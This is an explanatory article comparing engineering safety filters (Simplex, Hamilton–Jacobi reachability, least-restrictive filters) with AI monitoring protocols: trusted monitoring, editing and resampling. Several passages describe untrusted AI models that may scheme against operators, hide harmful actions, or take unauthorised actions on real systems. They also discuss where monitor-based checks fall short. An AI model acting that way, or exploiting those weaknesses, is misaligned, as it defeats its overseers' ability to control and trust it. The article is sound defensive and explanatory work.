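# Least-restrictive safety filters and AI monitoring protocols compared

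## What safety filters and monitoring protocols do

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. When the controller proposes an action, the filter tests whether the machine could still avoid disaster after taking it, and substitutes another action if not. Control engineers have built such filters for aircraft, road vehicles and walking robots. A monitoring protocol is a set of rules for checking the actions of an AI model that its operators do not trust. Typically, a weaker model that they do trust rates each proposed action for signs of harmful intent, and the protocol specifies what happens to suspicious actions.

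In both safety filters and monitoring protocols, a capable component proposes an action, a checker judges it, and the system responds before the action takes effect. The capable component has many names in the two literatures, including task policy, primary controller and generator. The term *nominal policy* covers them all.

The comparison now matters in practice because, in 2026, AI laboratories reported that their own agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software) had taken unauthorised actions on real systems. An obvious way to stop such actions is to check what an agent proposes before it is executed, and control engineers have about thirty years of experience with such checks.

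The two fields use the word "control" differently. In engineering, it means regulating a dynamical system, which involves managing its behaviour towards a desired outcome despite disturbances. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this definition. In AI safety research, "AI control" usually means limiting the harm that an untrusted model could do, even if it is trying to do harm.

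### A robot vacuum near the stairs

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the engineering field, includes the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The *state* is the collection of variables that suffices to predict how the system will behave: where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the furniture and the stairs are. An *action* is whatever the robot can change at once, such as the drive to its wheels. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *dynamics* are the law that turns one state into the next:

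*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *d*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the state at step *k*, *u*ₖ is the action, and *d*ₖ is the disturbance, which covers everything the model fails to predict, such as a wheel slipping on a rug or a worn motor. The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. For the vacuum, these might include lying at the bottom of the stairs and touching a toddler. Safety means that the state stays outside the failure set at every step from now on.

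That last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the robot is rolling along a single row of floor tiles towards a staircase and cannot turn. At each step it can raise its speed by one tile per step, hold it, or lower it by one, and it then moves at the new speed. It starts at two tiles per step with four free tiles ahead. If it speeds up, it moves three tiles and has one left. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but at the next step it can only slow to two tiles per step, so it goes down the stairs. If it had held its speed, it would have moved two tiles, braked to one, and stopped with a tile to spare.

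A checker that looked only for falls would therefore pass the action that made the fall certain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is already unsafe although it has not hit anything. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) uses a subtler case, in which a car's steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road but may have no way to stay on it. A filter therefore has to keep the system within a smaller region than the set of all states that are not yet failures. The largest such region is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which failure can still be avoided forever.

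### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Hsu and colleagues divide a safety filter into a fallback policy, a safety monitor and an intervention scheme. The other two parts depend on the fallback policy.

The *fallback policy* keeps the system safe without regard to the task. For the vacuum, it can be as simple as braking to a stop and staying put. A stationary robot on a clear floor will not fall down the stairs, but it will not clean anything either, and Hsu and colleagues note that some customers might return it for that reason. The fallback therefore should not stay in control for long.

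The *safety monitor* takes the current state and the proposed action and returns a number. By the formal definition, the number can be zero or above only if the system is not in failure now and the fallback could still keep it out of failure after the action, under every disturbance the designers have allowed for. A passing score therefore guarantees safety, given the assumptions, but a failing score does not prove danger, because a better fallback might have kept the system safe. For example, swerving might have saved a robot when braking alone could not. The quality of the fallback matters even when the filter rarely uses it, because a poor fallback makes the monitor fail harmless actions and the filter interfere with the work.

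The *intervention scheme* turns the proposed action into the one the machine executes. The simplest scheme is a switch, which executes the proposal if it passes the monitor and the fallback's action otherwise. Other schemes search for the acceptable action closest to the proposal. Any scheme must output an action that passes the monitor whenever the fallback's action would pass.

In the row-of-tiles example, the nominal policy proposes to speed up. The monitor simulates that action followed by braking, and the proposal fails because the simulated robot goes over the edge. The scheme brakes instead, so the robot moves one tile and has three left. At the next step, the nominal policy proposes another action, and the filter tests it independently of the last one. Each action that passes leaves the fallback available at the next step, so the engineer can repeat the argument to show that checking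 one step at a time keeps the robot safe at all later steps. The filter preserves the option to brake, but may go a whole working day without using it.

Some aircraft already use filters of this type. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The nominal policy in this case was a human pilot, and the fallback was a fixed manoeuvre that the system could carry out without determining why the pilot was flying at the ground.

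The design is attractive because it does not depend on the nominal policy. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter as a map from a state and a desired action to an actual action. The filter must first enforce safety, then keep the actual action as close as possible to the desired one. Because the map does not use the controller's inner workings, verifying the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification after each controller update. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter should raise confidence in a system, but designers still need some confidence in the primary controller. They add that the safety guarantee applies to a mathematical model, so it no longer holds if the real machine differs too much from that model.

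### The Simplex architecture

Much of this structure already appears in the Simplex architecture, a 1990s design for industrial computing. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) began *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* with a complaint about factories. In one anecdote, a research department finds a way to improve a plant's yield, but the line manager refuses to install it because the last person to change the control code brought the whole process down.

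The standard remedy for unreliable computers was to run several copies and take a majority vote, but copies share the same bugs. Voting also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the old majority outvotes them, but if engineers upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails.

Sha and colleagues proposed letting two redundant controllers produce different outputs as long as both meet the same safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep an airline passenger alive. New software can then run the plant while a trusted *safety unit*, holding a controller that engineers already rely on, stands ready to take over. To demonstrate this, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and inserted whatever bugs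 they liked. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but could not degrade it. They do not say how many bugs people tried, so this is better taken as an illustration than as a measured result.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later position paper by Sha, explains the principle using sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They restrict the fast program so that it can reorder the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. They then check in a single pass that the output is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program is, and Sha notes that this would be true even if a person took the fast program's place.

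It is easy to check whether a list is in order, but there may be no way to determine whether a steering command is correct. A command of unknown quality is still safe to execute if it leads to a state that the simple controller can handle, so Sha proposed checking that instead. He would reject any command that might lead to instability and allow the rest. Safety filters are based on this idea. The Boeing 777 uses a version of it, with a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a backup based on the long-used control laws of the Boeing 747. The sophisticated controller flies the aircraft, which should stay within the limits that the backup can manage.

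In its current textbook form, the Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module that switches between them. The module switches back to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes explicit. Safety filters generalise this scheme because they can either switch controllers or make a small correction.

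Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) later showed, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, that checks at run time can replace the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance, so designers can use a neural network as the backup. *S3A* (2012) applied the design to security. Its decision module monitored the state of both the computer and the machine to guard against malware in the complex controller. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language models, with a verified safe controller as a backup to the learned one.

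### Trusted monitoring, editing and resampling

The concepts behind robot safety filters can also be applied to language models, at least in theory. *Human–AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats a chatbot's next sentence as its action and includes the conversation so far and the user's mental state in the state. In the paper's example, a child asks for help with preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, which is harmless in itself, but a few steps later a metal bowl is in the microwave. A filter would have changed the sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl. This example has the same structure as the vacuum and the stairs, but *f* is missing, because no one has an equation for how children respond to advice, or for what happens to a company's servers when an agent edits a configuration file.

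Monitoring protocols do not use such an equation, and their designers make the more pessimistic assumption that the nominal policy may be working against its operators. It may have its own aims, know about the checks, and prefer harmful actions that look ordinary. Operators need not believe this about any particular model, but they plan for it because they cannot rule it out, just as a bank may require two signatures on a large transfer without suspecting the clerk. To check the untrusted model, they have a small amount of human attention and a weaker model, which they trust partly because it seems too limited to scheme with much success.

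*Trusted monitoring* is the basic arrangement. The trusted model reads each action that the untrusted model proposes, along with the task and perhaps the record of earlier steps, and gives it a suspicion score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the protocol blocks those above it or sends them to a person. The threshold depends heavily on how many actions people have time to inspect. If they can inspect one in a hundred, the operators can set the threshold so that about one in a hundred scores above it.

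*Editing* is meant to keep the useful part of a suspicious action. Before anything runs, the trusted model rewrites the action to do only what the task requires. For example, if the untrusted model writes a function that sorts customer records and also opens a network connection for no evident reason, the edited function only sorts the records. Editing can lower quality because the trusted model is weaker and may not manage a good rewrite on hard tasks, which are the reason for using the stronger model at all.

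*Resampling* means drawing another action from the untrusted model at the same point in the task. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so a second draw tends to differ from the first. If the first was an odd way of doing something legitimate, the second will often look normal and the work can go on. The protocol needs a rule for choosing among the draws, such as executing the least suspicious one, and it can call in a person after several suspicious draws in a row.

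Designers can combine the three and rarely intend any of them to be used alone. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as adopting defence-in-depth, which layers safeguards across training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that no single failure is decisive. Casper and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. This bears directly on the trusted model, because a monitoring protocol is only as sound as the operators' grounds for trusting the monitor. A suspicion score also has no equivalent of the filter's one-way guarantee.

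The approaches differ on five main questions.

| Question | Safety filter | Monitoring protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What do designers assume about the nominal policy? | It may be faulty, learned or human; its aims do not enter the design | It may be working against its operators |
| What must they have in advance? | A model of the dynamics, a failure set and a fallback policy | A model they trust and some human time |
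| What does the checker estimate? | Whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the action | How suspicious the action looks |
| What follows a failed check? | The fallback's action, or a nearby action that passes | Editing, resampling, blocking or human review |
| What supports the claim of safety? | In the strongest cases a proof, valid within the model's assumptions | Mainly trials in which a model attempts harm |

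## The safe set and the least-restrictive filter

For example, a car is driving straight at a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s each second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A computer chooses the acceleration every 0.1 seconds and holds it until the next choice. The state consists of the gap to the wall and the car's speed. The failure set contains every state in which the gap is below zero, so a car that comes to rest just touching the wall has not failed.

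### Failures and doomed states

Like the robot that sped up towards the stairs, the car can be doomed, or certain to fail whatever it does, before it hits anything. At 20 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, it hits the wall at about 9 m/s even if it brakes as hard as possible. A car at speed *v* needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, so the doomed states are those in which the gap is smaller than that but not yet negative.

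No computer can check infinitely many future steps one by one, so engineers rely on *controlled invariance*. A set of states Ω is controlled-invariant if there is a policy π such that, for every state *x* in Ω and every disturbance *d* the designers allow for, the next state *f*(*x*, π(*x*), *d*) is also in Ω. Checking one step is enough because the same policy can be applied again from the next state, which is also in Ω. A controlled-invariant set that contains no failures is a safe set.

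The states in which the car is parked short of the wall form a safe set, since leaving the brake on keeps the car there. The states with a gap of at least 10 metres don't form a safe set, because a car 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s will leave that set whatever it does. A more useful safe set contains all states with a gap of at least *v*²/8. Gentle braking at 4 m/s² keeps the car inside this set, but a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a gap of 50 metres to be in it. The maximal safe set contains all states with a gap of at least *v*²/16. Full braking keeps the car inside it, and from any state outside it even full braking can't stop the car before the wall.

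Every system has exactly one maximal safe set, although it may be empty. If two sets are safe, so is their union, because in each state the system can follow the policy for a set containing that state. The union of all safe sets is therefore safe, and no safe set can be larger.

### The safety value function

A formula from school physics gives the boundary for the car, but most machines have no such formula, so engineers have to compute the boundary by working backwards from failure. They begin with a margin function *g*(*x*), which is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. A common choice is the distance to the nearest failure. For the car, *g*(*x*) can be the gap.

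The safety value function *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from *x* if it avoids failure as well as it can while the disturbances are as bad as they can be. Hsu and colleagues compute it with this recursion:

*V*ₖ(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }

The computation starts at a final step, where *V* equals *g*, and works backward one step at a time. At each step, the value of a state is the smaller of the system's current margin and the value of the next state under the best action and the worst disturbance. Taking the smaller number means that a failure now still counts even if the system is safe later.

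For the car at 20 m/s, one step of full braking covers 1.96 metres, so the first pass of the recursion gives a negative value to every gap shorter than that. The car is slightly slower in the following step and covers 1.88 metres, so the second pass moves the boundary to 3.84 metres. After ten passes it stands at 16 metres. After 25 passes the simulated car has had time to stop, and the boundary stays at 25 metres however many more passes the computer makes. At other speeds the number of passes differs, but the result always has the same form:

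*V* = gap − *v*²/16

With a gap of 30 metres at 20 m/s, the value is 5, and a car that brakes fully will stop 5 metres short of the wall. With a gap of 20 metres the value is −5. The maximal safe set is the set of states where *V* is zero or more.

So far the car has had no disturbances. To include them, the recursion treats the world as an opponent who picks *d* to cause a failure. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, point out that the order of the max and the min gives this opponent an advantage, because it chooses after seeing the controller's action. For example, a robot that meets a person in a corridor is always blocked if it has to commit to the left or the right and the person then steps to the same side, but it could always get past if it could react to the person's step. A guarantee computed with the opponent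 moving second also holds against an opponent who knows less.

For the car, the opponent is the road surface. Suppose its grip limits maximum braking to somewhere between 6 and 8 m/s². In the worst case the limit is 6 at every step, and the stopping distance is 33.3 metres. Tomlin and colleagues treat a column of automated vehicles in the same way. The following vehicles can measure the distance to the column in front but cannot predict its acceleration. That acceleration is the disturbance, and the following vehicles must be able to avoid a collision whatever value it takes.

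The mathematics comes from pursuit games. Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, distinguished games of kind, in which the pursuer either catches the evader or does not, from games of degree, in which the players compete over how close the pursuer gets. He showed that good play in the game of degree also wins the game of kind. This is why *V* can be a distance even though a state is either safe or unsafe. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, and engineers call the method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

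### The switching filter

Once *V* is known, the filter tests a proposed action *u* in state *x* by computing the worst-case next value, which is the minimum over *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)). If this value is at least zero, the filter passes *u*. Otherwise it applies the optimal avoiding action, which is the one with the highest worst-case next value.

In the dry-road example, a car that cruises for one step travels 2 metres and keeps its speed, so the next value of *V* is the gap minus 27 metres, 25 for stopping and 2 for the step. The filter therefore lets the car cruise while the gap is at least 27 metres. Speeding up at 3 m/s² would need a gap of 27.8 metres. Full braking leaves *V* unchanged, so the filter allows it in every state from which the car can still stop. This means the filter always has an action it can apply, as long as it was switched on in time.

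With the true safety value function, the monitor's guarantee also holds in the other direction. If the worst-case next value is negative, no policy could guarantee safety after the action.

Suppose the nominal policy always proposes to hold the current speed, and the car starts 28.9 metres from the wall. The filter passes the first proposal, and the car moves to 26.9 metres from the wall. The filter then brakes fully for two steps. By then the car has slowed to 18.4 m/s and would cover less than 2 metres in a step at constant speed, so the filter passes the next proposal. After that the filter brakes for 23 steps in a row, and the car stops 6 centimetres from the wall.

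The ride would be uncomfortable because the filter repeatedly brakes and releases. Hsu and colleagues describe this chatter near the edge of the maximal safe set when a nominal policy keeps trying to leave it. The filter also brakes harder than necessary. With a gap of 26 metres at 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² would have passed the test, but the filter uses the optimal avoiding action, which is always the one that gains the most margin. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reduce the jerkiness by computing the full set of safe actions in each state and choosing a replacement from it. Control barrier functions are another way to make interventions smooth.

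### When the filter should act

Many published filters test the present state instead of the proposed action. They leave the nominal policy alone while *V*(*x*) is above zero and take over when it reaches zero. This would be enough if the filter could react instantly, but a delay can make it intervene too late. When the car's gap is 25.5 metres, the value is 0.5, so the filter does nothing. A tenth of a second later the gap is 23.5 metres, and the car can no longer avoid a collision.

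Engineers usually deal with this by activating the filter a little early, at a margin they tune by hand. Borquez (2026) computes the margin instead, in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*. The method takes the set of doomed and failed states and adds every state from which the system could enter that set within one control step, assuming the most harmful action and disturbance possible. The filter takes over anywhere in this expanded set. If the car's engine can add at most 3 m/s², the filter would act below 27.8 metres whatever the nominal policy proposes. That is a little more restrictive than testing the action itself, since a car that is only cruising is safe down to 27 metres.

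Borquez tested the idea on a simulated robot that moves at a fixed 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles, steered by a nominal policy that ignores them. He ran each filter 100 times at each of four control steps, from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. The ordinary filter kept the robot safe in 5 to 11 runs out of 100, and the filter with the expanded set kept it safe in 67 to 86. The remaining collisions were also shallower. At a step of 0.4 seconds, the median depth to which the robot entered an obstacle fell from 46 to 12 millimetres.

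This is a large improvement, but the filter still fails in at least 14 runs out of 100, despite the paper's proof that it should guarantee safety. Borquez explains that the proof assumes the avoiding policy can keep the system safe once it takes over, but that policy was calculated as if it could change its action at any instant. In the simulation, it also has to hold each action for a full step. The grid may also have contributed, since its points were 2 centimetres apart and the typical collision with the expanded set was shallower than that.

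The recursion above avoids this problem because it works in control steps and gives the avoiding policy no more freedom than it will really have. Designers must still check that the system stays safe between steps, though the car needs no extra check because its gap only ever shrinks. Borquez notes, however, that discrete-time methods are much less developed and that existing software rarely supports them.

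### Separating safety from performance

Hsu and colleagues state the case for the least-restrictive filter as a proposition about what they call the perfect safety filter. For each state *x*, let *U*ˢ(*x*) be the set of actions that keep the next state inside the maximal safe set under every allowed disturbance. Then there is a filter φ with three properties:

1. φ(*x*, *u*) is in *U*ˢ(*x*) wherever that set is not empty.
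2. φ(*x*, *u*) = *u* whenever *u* is already in *U*ˢ(*x*).
3. The filtered system meets the original safety requirement.

The switching filter is one example. The proposition also establishes that the best performance achievable with a safe policy equals the best achievable with any policy, safe or not, run through the filter.

The second claim holds because every filtered policy is safe, so none can outperform the best safe policy, and the best safe policy performs just as well with the filter as without it. The filter passes every action that policy proposes. If the policy ever proposed an action outside *U*ˢ(*x*), some disturbance could push the system out of the maximal safe set, where failure can no longer be avoided in the worst case, so the policy would not be safe.

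So one team can design the filter without knowing the task, and another can design the nominal policy without thinking about safety. The car's filter is the same whether the car delivers parcels or races. Hsu and colleagues report that this separation has been especially useful in machine learning, where an algorithm can try actions on a physical robot, including bad ones, while the filter prevents damage.

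The equality depends on using the maximal safe set. Suppose a driver 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s wants to be parked against it as soon as possible. With the least-restrictive filter, the driver can brake as late as possible and stop in about 3.8 seconds. With a filter built on the gentle 4 m/s² set, stopping takes 5 seconds. Both filters are safe, but the second rules out the fastest safe way to reach the wall and stop.

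The policy a designer actually has also falls short of the best policy that could run behind the filter. A nominal policy designed without regard to the filter may trigger it constantly, like the car that cruised to within 27 metres and then threw its passengers forward. A policy that began to slow down at 100 metres would have passed the filter at every step and given a better ride, but the filter does not supply that policy. Hsu and colleagues describe several projects that give up part of the separation for this reason. In one, the learning algorithm's reward included the safety value function, so the algorithm learned to stay away from the boundary. The filter then intervened less often, and learning improved.

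### What "least restrictive" ranks

One filter is less restrictive than another if it passes every action that the other passes, in every state, and some actions that the other blocks. The switching filter is the least restrictive filter that guarantees safety, because passing any action it blocks would let the system leave the maximal safe set. This ranking compares which actions filters pass, not how often they intervene, which depends on what the nominal policy proposes.

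A less restrictive filter can intervene more often. Suppose the wall is at the end of a dead-end road, and the nominal policy turns into the road and holds its speed. The least-restrictive filter allows the turn, because the car can still stop, and then overrides 25 actions near the wall. A stricter filter that kept the car out of dead-end roads would override only one action, at the junction. The ranking also doesn't cover what the filter does when it intervenes. The proposition requires only that the replacement be safe, so a filter that always slams on the brakes and one that brakes as gently as it can may be equally unrestrictive.

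Researchers compare monitoring protocols differently, by how much task performance each one keeps at a given level of safety. They run the untrusted model on a set of tasks under each protocol and estimate how often a harmful action would get through if the model attempted one. If two protocols each let through one attempt in a hundred, and the model completes 90% of its tasks under the first and 80% under the second, the first is better.

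Restrictiveness and performance at a given level of safety can disagree. A filter that forbade the car to reverse would be more restrictive than one that allowed it, but it would not reduce performance on a task that never requires reversing. Restrictiveness compares filters across every task and nominal policy at once, but it cannot rank two filters when each allows something the other blocks. Performance at a given level of safety can rank any two protocols, but only for the models and tasks in the trial, and it does not show how much better an ideal protocol would do. Control engineers can define the ideal filter, at least in theory, from the maximal safe set.

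### Where the term came from

Tomlin and colleagues trace the idea to 1962, when the logician Alonzo Church, studying digital circuits, asked how to choose a circuit's responses so that it behaves correctly whatever inputs arrive. For a system with finitely many states, the solution starts with all the allowed states and removes each one from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does. It repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. This is the recursion for *V* with only two values, safe and unsafe.

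Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, formulated the problem for factories and other systems that move from event to event. A supervisor watches the sequence of events and can disable some of them but not others. A designer specifies which sequences are legal, and the task is to find the largest collection of legal sequences that a supervisor can enforce. The maximal safe set plays the same role for states.

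The phrase took shape in the 1990s in work on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches. *Control Synthesis for a Class of Hybrid Systems Subject to Configuration-Based Safety* (Heymann, Lin and Meyer, 1997), a NASA report, calls a controller minimally restrictive if it acts only when a violation is imminent and then does no more than prevent it. More exactly, the controller must never interfere with any other controller that is already legal. An engineer can then add a second controller for efficiency without proving the safety of the combination again. The report's main example is a steam boiler, a standard test problem at the time. A related paper by Heymann, Lin and Meyer, *Synthesis of Minimally Restrictive Legal Controllers for a Class of Hybrid Systems*, offers "minimally-interventive" as a synonym, which may be one source of the confusion between how restrictive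 a controller is and how often it intervenes.

Lygeros and co-authors used the term "least restrictive" in *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems* (1999). Their method first finds the whole class of least restrictive controllers that satisfy the most important objective, safety, and then picks the most efficient controller in that class. A year later, Tomlin and colleagues defined a controller as a map from each state to a set of permitted inputs. Under that definition, the least restrictive controller is the one with the largest sets.

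### Systems that switch between modes

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) extends the least-restrictive filter to hybrid systems, which have several modes of operation, each with its own dynamics. Some mode changes are chosen, such as switching on an engine, and others are forced, such as a robot leaving the ground. The filter first checks the mode change that the nominal policy proposes and allows it if the state just after the change has a value of at least zero. If not, it uses the change with the highest value instead, which may be no change at all. It then applies the ordinary filter to the continuous action in the resulting mode.

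One of their simulated examples is a one-kilogram jumping robot that can push against the ground but has no control in the air, so its take-off determines whether a jump ends in a collision. The robot has to cross obstacles taller than its half-metre leg, and the nominal policy does not account for them. When the policy only pushes the robot forwards, the filter makes the robot jump only when a collision is close. It intervenes earlier at the second obstacle because the robot's velocity after the first jump makes the next jump harder.

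In the other example, a spacecraft can fire its thrusters for 60 seconds and must then let them cool for 300. A position that would be safe with the thrusters ready can be unsafe while they cool, so the filter must track the mode and the time as well as the position. The nominal policy does nothing, and the filter fires the thrusters when drifting would lead to a collision.

The filter needed less than 0.2 milliseconds per decision in both examples because the difficult step, computing *V*, had been done beforehand. The examples are demonstrations on a handful of trajectories and do not give failure rates. The continuous stage also waits for the value to reach exactly zero, the rule that failed so often in the simulation with control steps. Exact reachable sets for hybrid systems are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can compute them in every case, however fast the computer. The paper's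 algorithm therefore gives an approximation and may never finish on some systems.

### The cost of the maximal safe set

Even without modes, *V* takes a lot of computation. The usual method stores a value for every point on a grid over the state space. With 100 points per variable, the car with its two variables needs 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Borquez's small robot, with two coordinates and a heading, already took about five million. The work grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables, and for hybrid systems it also grows with the square of the number of modes.

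Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six continuous state variables, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the same figure for systems on which engineers have used the method in practice. Even six can be too many. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues judged a grid unsuitable for a simulated rocket with six variables and instead trained a neural network to approximate the value function, which took about two hours on one graphics processor.

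Neural networks have extended the approach to much larger systems. Ganai and colleagues list published results on systems with as many as 112 state variables, most of them laser-scanner readings, and on one whose input was camera images. But a network's approximate value function can be positive where the true one is negative, and the filter will then allow an action that makes failure unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters that rely on such networks alone have no guarantees. Statistical tests can bound the error with high confidence if the conditions in use resemble those in testing.

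Engineers can instead use a smaller set that they are sure is safe. Control barrier functions define such a set with a formula. Other filters simulate the fallback policy, as the robot vacuum's did, and require it to reach some small set already known to be safe, such as standing still. How much these filters permit depends on the fallback and on how many steps they simulate. With full braking as the fallback and 25 braking steps simulated after the action, the car's filter again lets it cruise down to 27 metres. With gentle braking at 4 m/s² and a long enough simulation, the filter stops the cruising at 52 metres. With full braking but only ten simulated steps, the car can slow by only 8 m/s before the simulation ends, so at 20 m/s the filter would reject every action, even with no obstacle ahead.

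A crude fallback, such as braking to a stop, is sometimes good enough. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot can move safely through an unmapped building if its filter treats everything it has not yet seen as solid and rejects any action after which it could not stop within the space it knows to be free. The car could drive in fog on the same principle, but at 20 m/s it would need 27 metres of visible clear road. The proof assumes that nothing else moves, so its guarantee would not hold if another car came out of the fog.

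### Robots that freeze

A filter can be least restrictive and still block nearly everything, because the maximal safe set shrinks as designers allow for more disturbances. If the car must be ready for grip as poor as 6 m/s², its filter makes it stop cruising 35.3 metres from the obstacle instead of 27, and on dry days those extra 8 metres or so are unnecessary. If the obstacle is a crowd, and the filter must be ready for anyone in it to step in front of the robot at any moment, standing still may be the only action left.

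Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that never found a provably safe way to merge onto a moderately busy motorway and took the exit instead. Ganai and colleagues list excessive caution as one of the main drawbacks of planning for the worst case.

A safety guarantee covers only a stated class of failures under stated conditions, such as certain roads, weather and speeds. Hsu and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection, sometimes made by critics, that engineers who want guarantees are demanding absolute safety. The reply is fair, but it leaves designers with the hard choice of which conditions to assume. If they assume a grip of at least 6 m/s² and the car meets ice, the proof no longer applies, but allowing for ice everywhere would make the car drive very slowly.

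One way to give the robot more freedom is to adjust the filter's assumptions during operation, for example by narrowing the range of movements it expects from a pedestrian who has behaved predictably so far. The filter can then usually no longer guarantee safety for all future time, since the pedestrian may stop being predictable. Another way is to require only that the system stay safe with a probability of, say, 99.9%. Failures can then happen even when every assumption holds, and they tend to come from rare events to which the model assigned a low probability. Hsu and colleagues consider such a guarantee reasonable for a robot vacuum, which may bump into things occasionally, but are much more wary of it for self-driving cars.

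## Whether the guarantee survives a hostile policy

The braking car's filter stops the car 6 centimetres from the wall when the nominal policy keeps proposing to cruise. The car would be just as safe if the policy were trying to hit the wall, because the filter tests each action regardless of why the policy chose it. Hsu and colleagues prove that every safety filter provides this guarantee when its premises hold. Those premises are realistic for a car on a test track, but several fail for an AI agent on a company's servers.

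### The safety filter theorem

The theorem allows for filters that cannot observe the state exactly. It uses an *information state*, η, which contains all the information the filter has so far. In the worst-case version, η is a set of states that is certain to include the real one. If the filter can observe the state exactly, η is the state itself, *x*.

Let π be the fallback policy. Let Ω be the set of information states from which the fallback avoids failure forever, whichever of the possible states is the real one and whatever the allowed disturbances do. Hsu and colleagues then give two definitions:

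1. A *safety monitor* is a function Δ(η, *u*) that can be zero or above only if η rules out a failure now and the next information state is in Ω under every allowed disturbance.
2. A fallback policy, a safety monitor and an intervention scheme φ form a *safety filter* if, whenever Δ(η, π(η)) ≥ 0, it is also true that Δ(η, φ(η, *u*)) ≥ 0 for every proposed action *u*. So if the fallback's action passes the monitor, the filter's output passes too.

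The theorem states that if the fallback's action passes at the start, the filtered system never enters the failure set, whatever the nominal policy.

The proof is by induction. The fallback's action passes at the first step, so by the second definition the filter's output also passes. By the first definition, the system is then not in failure, and its next information state is in Ω. The fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, so the fallback's action passes again and the argument repeats.

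Hsu and colleagues treat this as following directly from the definitions, but the last step needs one more condition. The first definition allows a monitor to reject safe actions, including the fallback's action in a state where the fallback is safe. The second definition doesn't specify what the filter must do in that case. A switching filter avoids the problem because it applies the fallback whenever the monitor rejects a proposal, and inside Ω the fallback is safe whatever score the monitor gives it. A filter that searches for a nearby acceptable action must also apply the fallback when it finds none.

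The nominal policy enters the proof only through *u*, and both definitions cover every *u*. The guarantee therefore holds even if the policy is random, incompetent or malicious, and even if it knows exactly how the filter works. But the guarantee only keeps the car out of the failure set, so a hostile policy can still refuse to drive or make the passengers sick.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), extends the result to filters that sometimes make mistakes. The opponent in its analysis sees the true state, all the noise so far and the full set of actions the filter is about to accept before proposing an action. Let *a*ₜ be an upper limit on the chance that the accepted set at step *t* contains an unsafe action, and let *c* be the chance that the safety proof made at design time is wrong. The chance of a failure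 is then at most the sum of all the *a*ₜ plus *c*. With 1,000 steps, a limit of one in 100,000 at each step and a *c* of 0.1%, the chance of a failure is at most 1.1%. This holds even if a hostile policy replaces the original one mid-run. The limit has to apply to the accepted set as a whole because a hostile policy would pick an unsafe action if the set contained one.

Monitoring protocols also don't assume the policy is trustworthy, but they need new trials for each new model, whereas a filter's proof already covers the new model. However, the proof holds only if several other assumptions are true. Someone must have specified the failure set, and the filter must have access to the exact state or a set of states certain to contain it. Disturbances must stay within their stated bounds, the fallback must work, and the system must start in a safe state. Every action must also pass through the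 filter.

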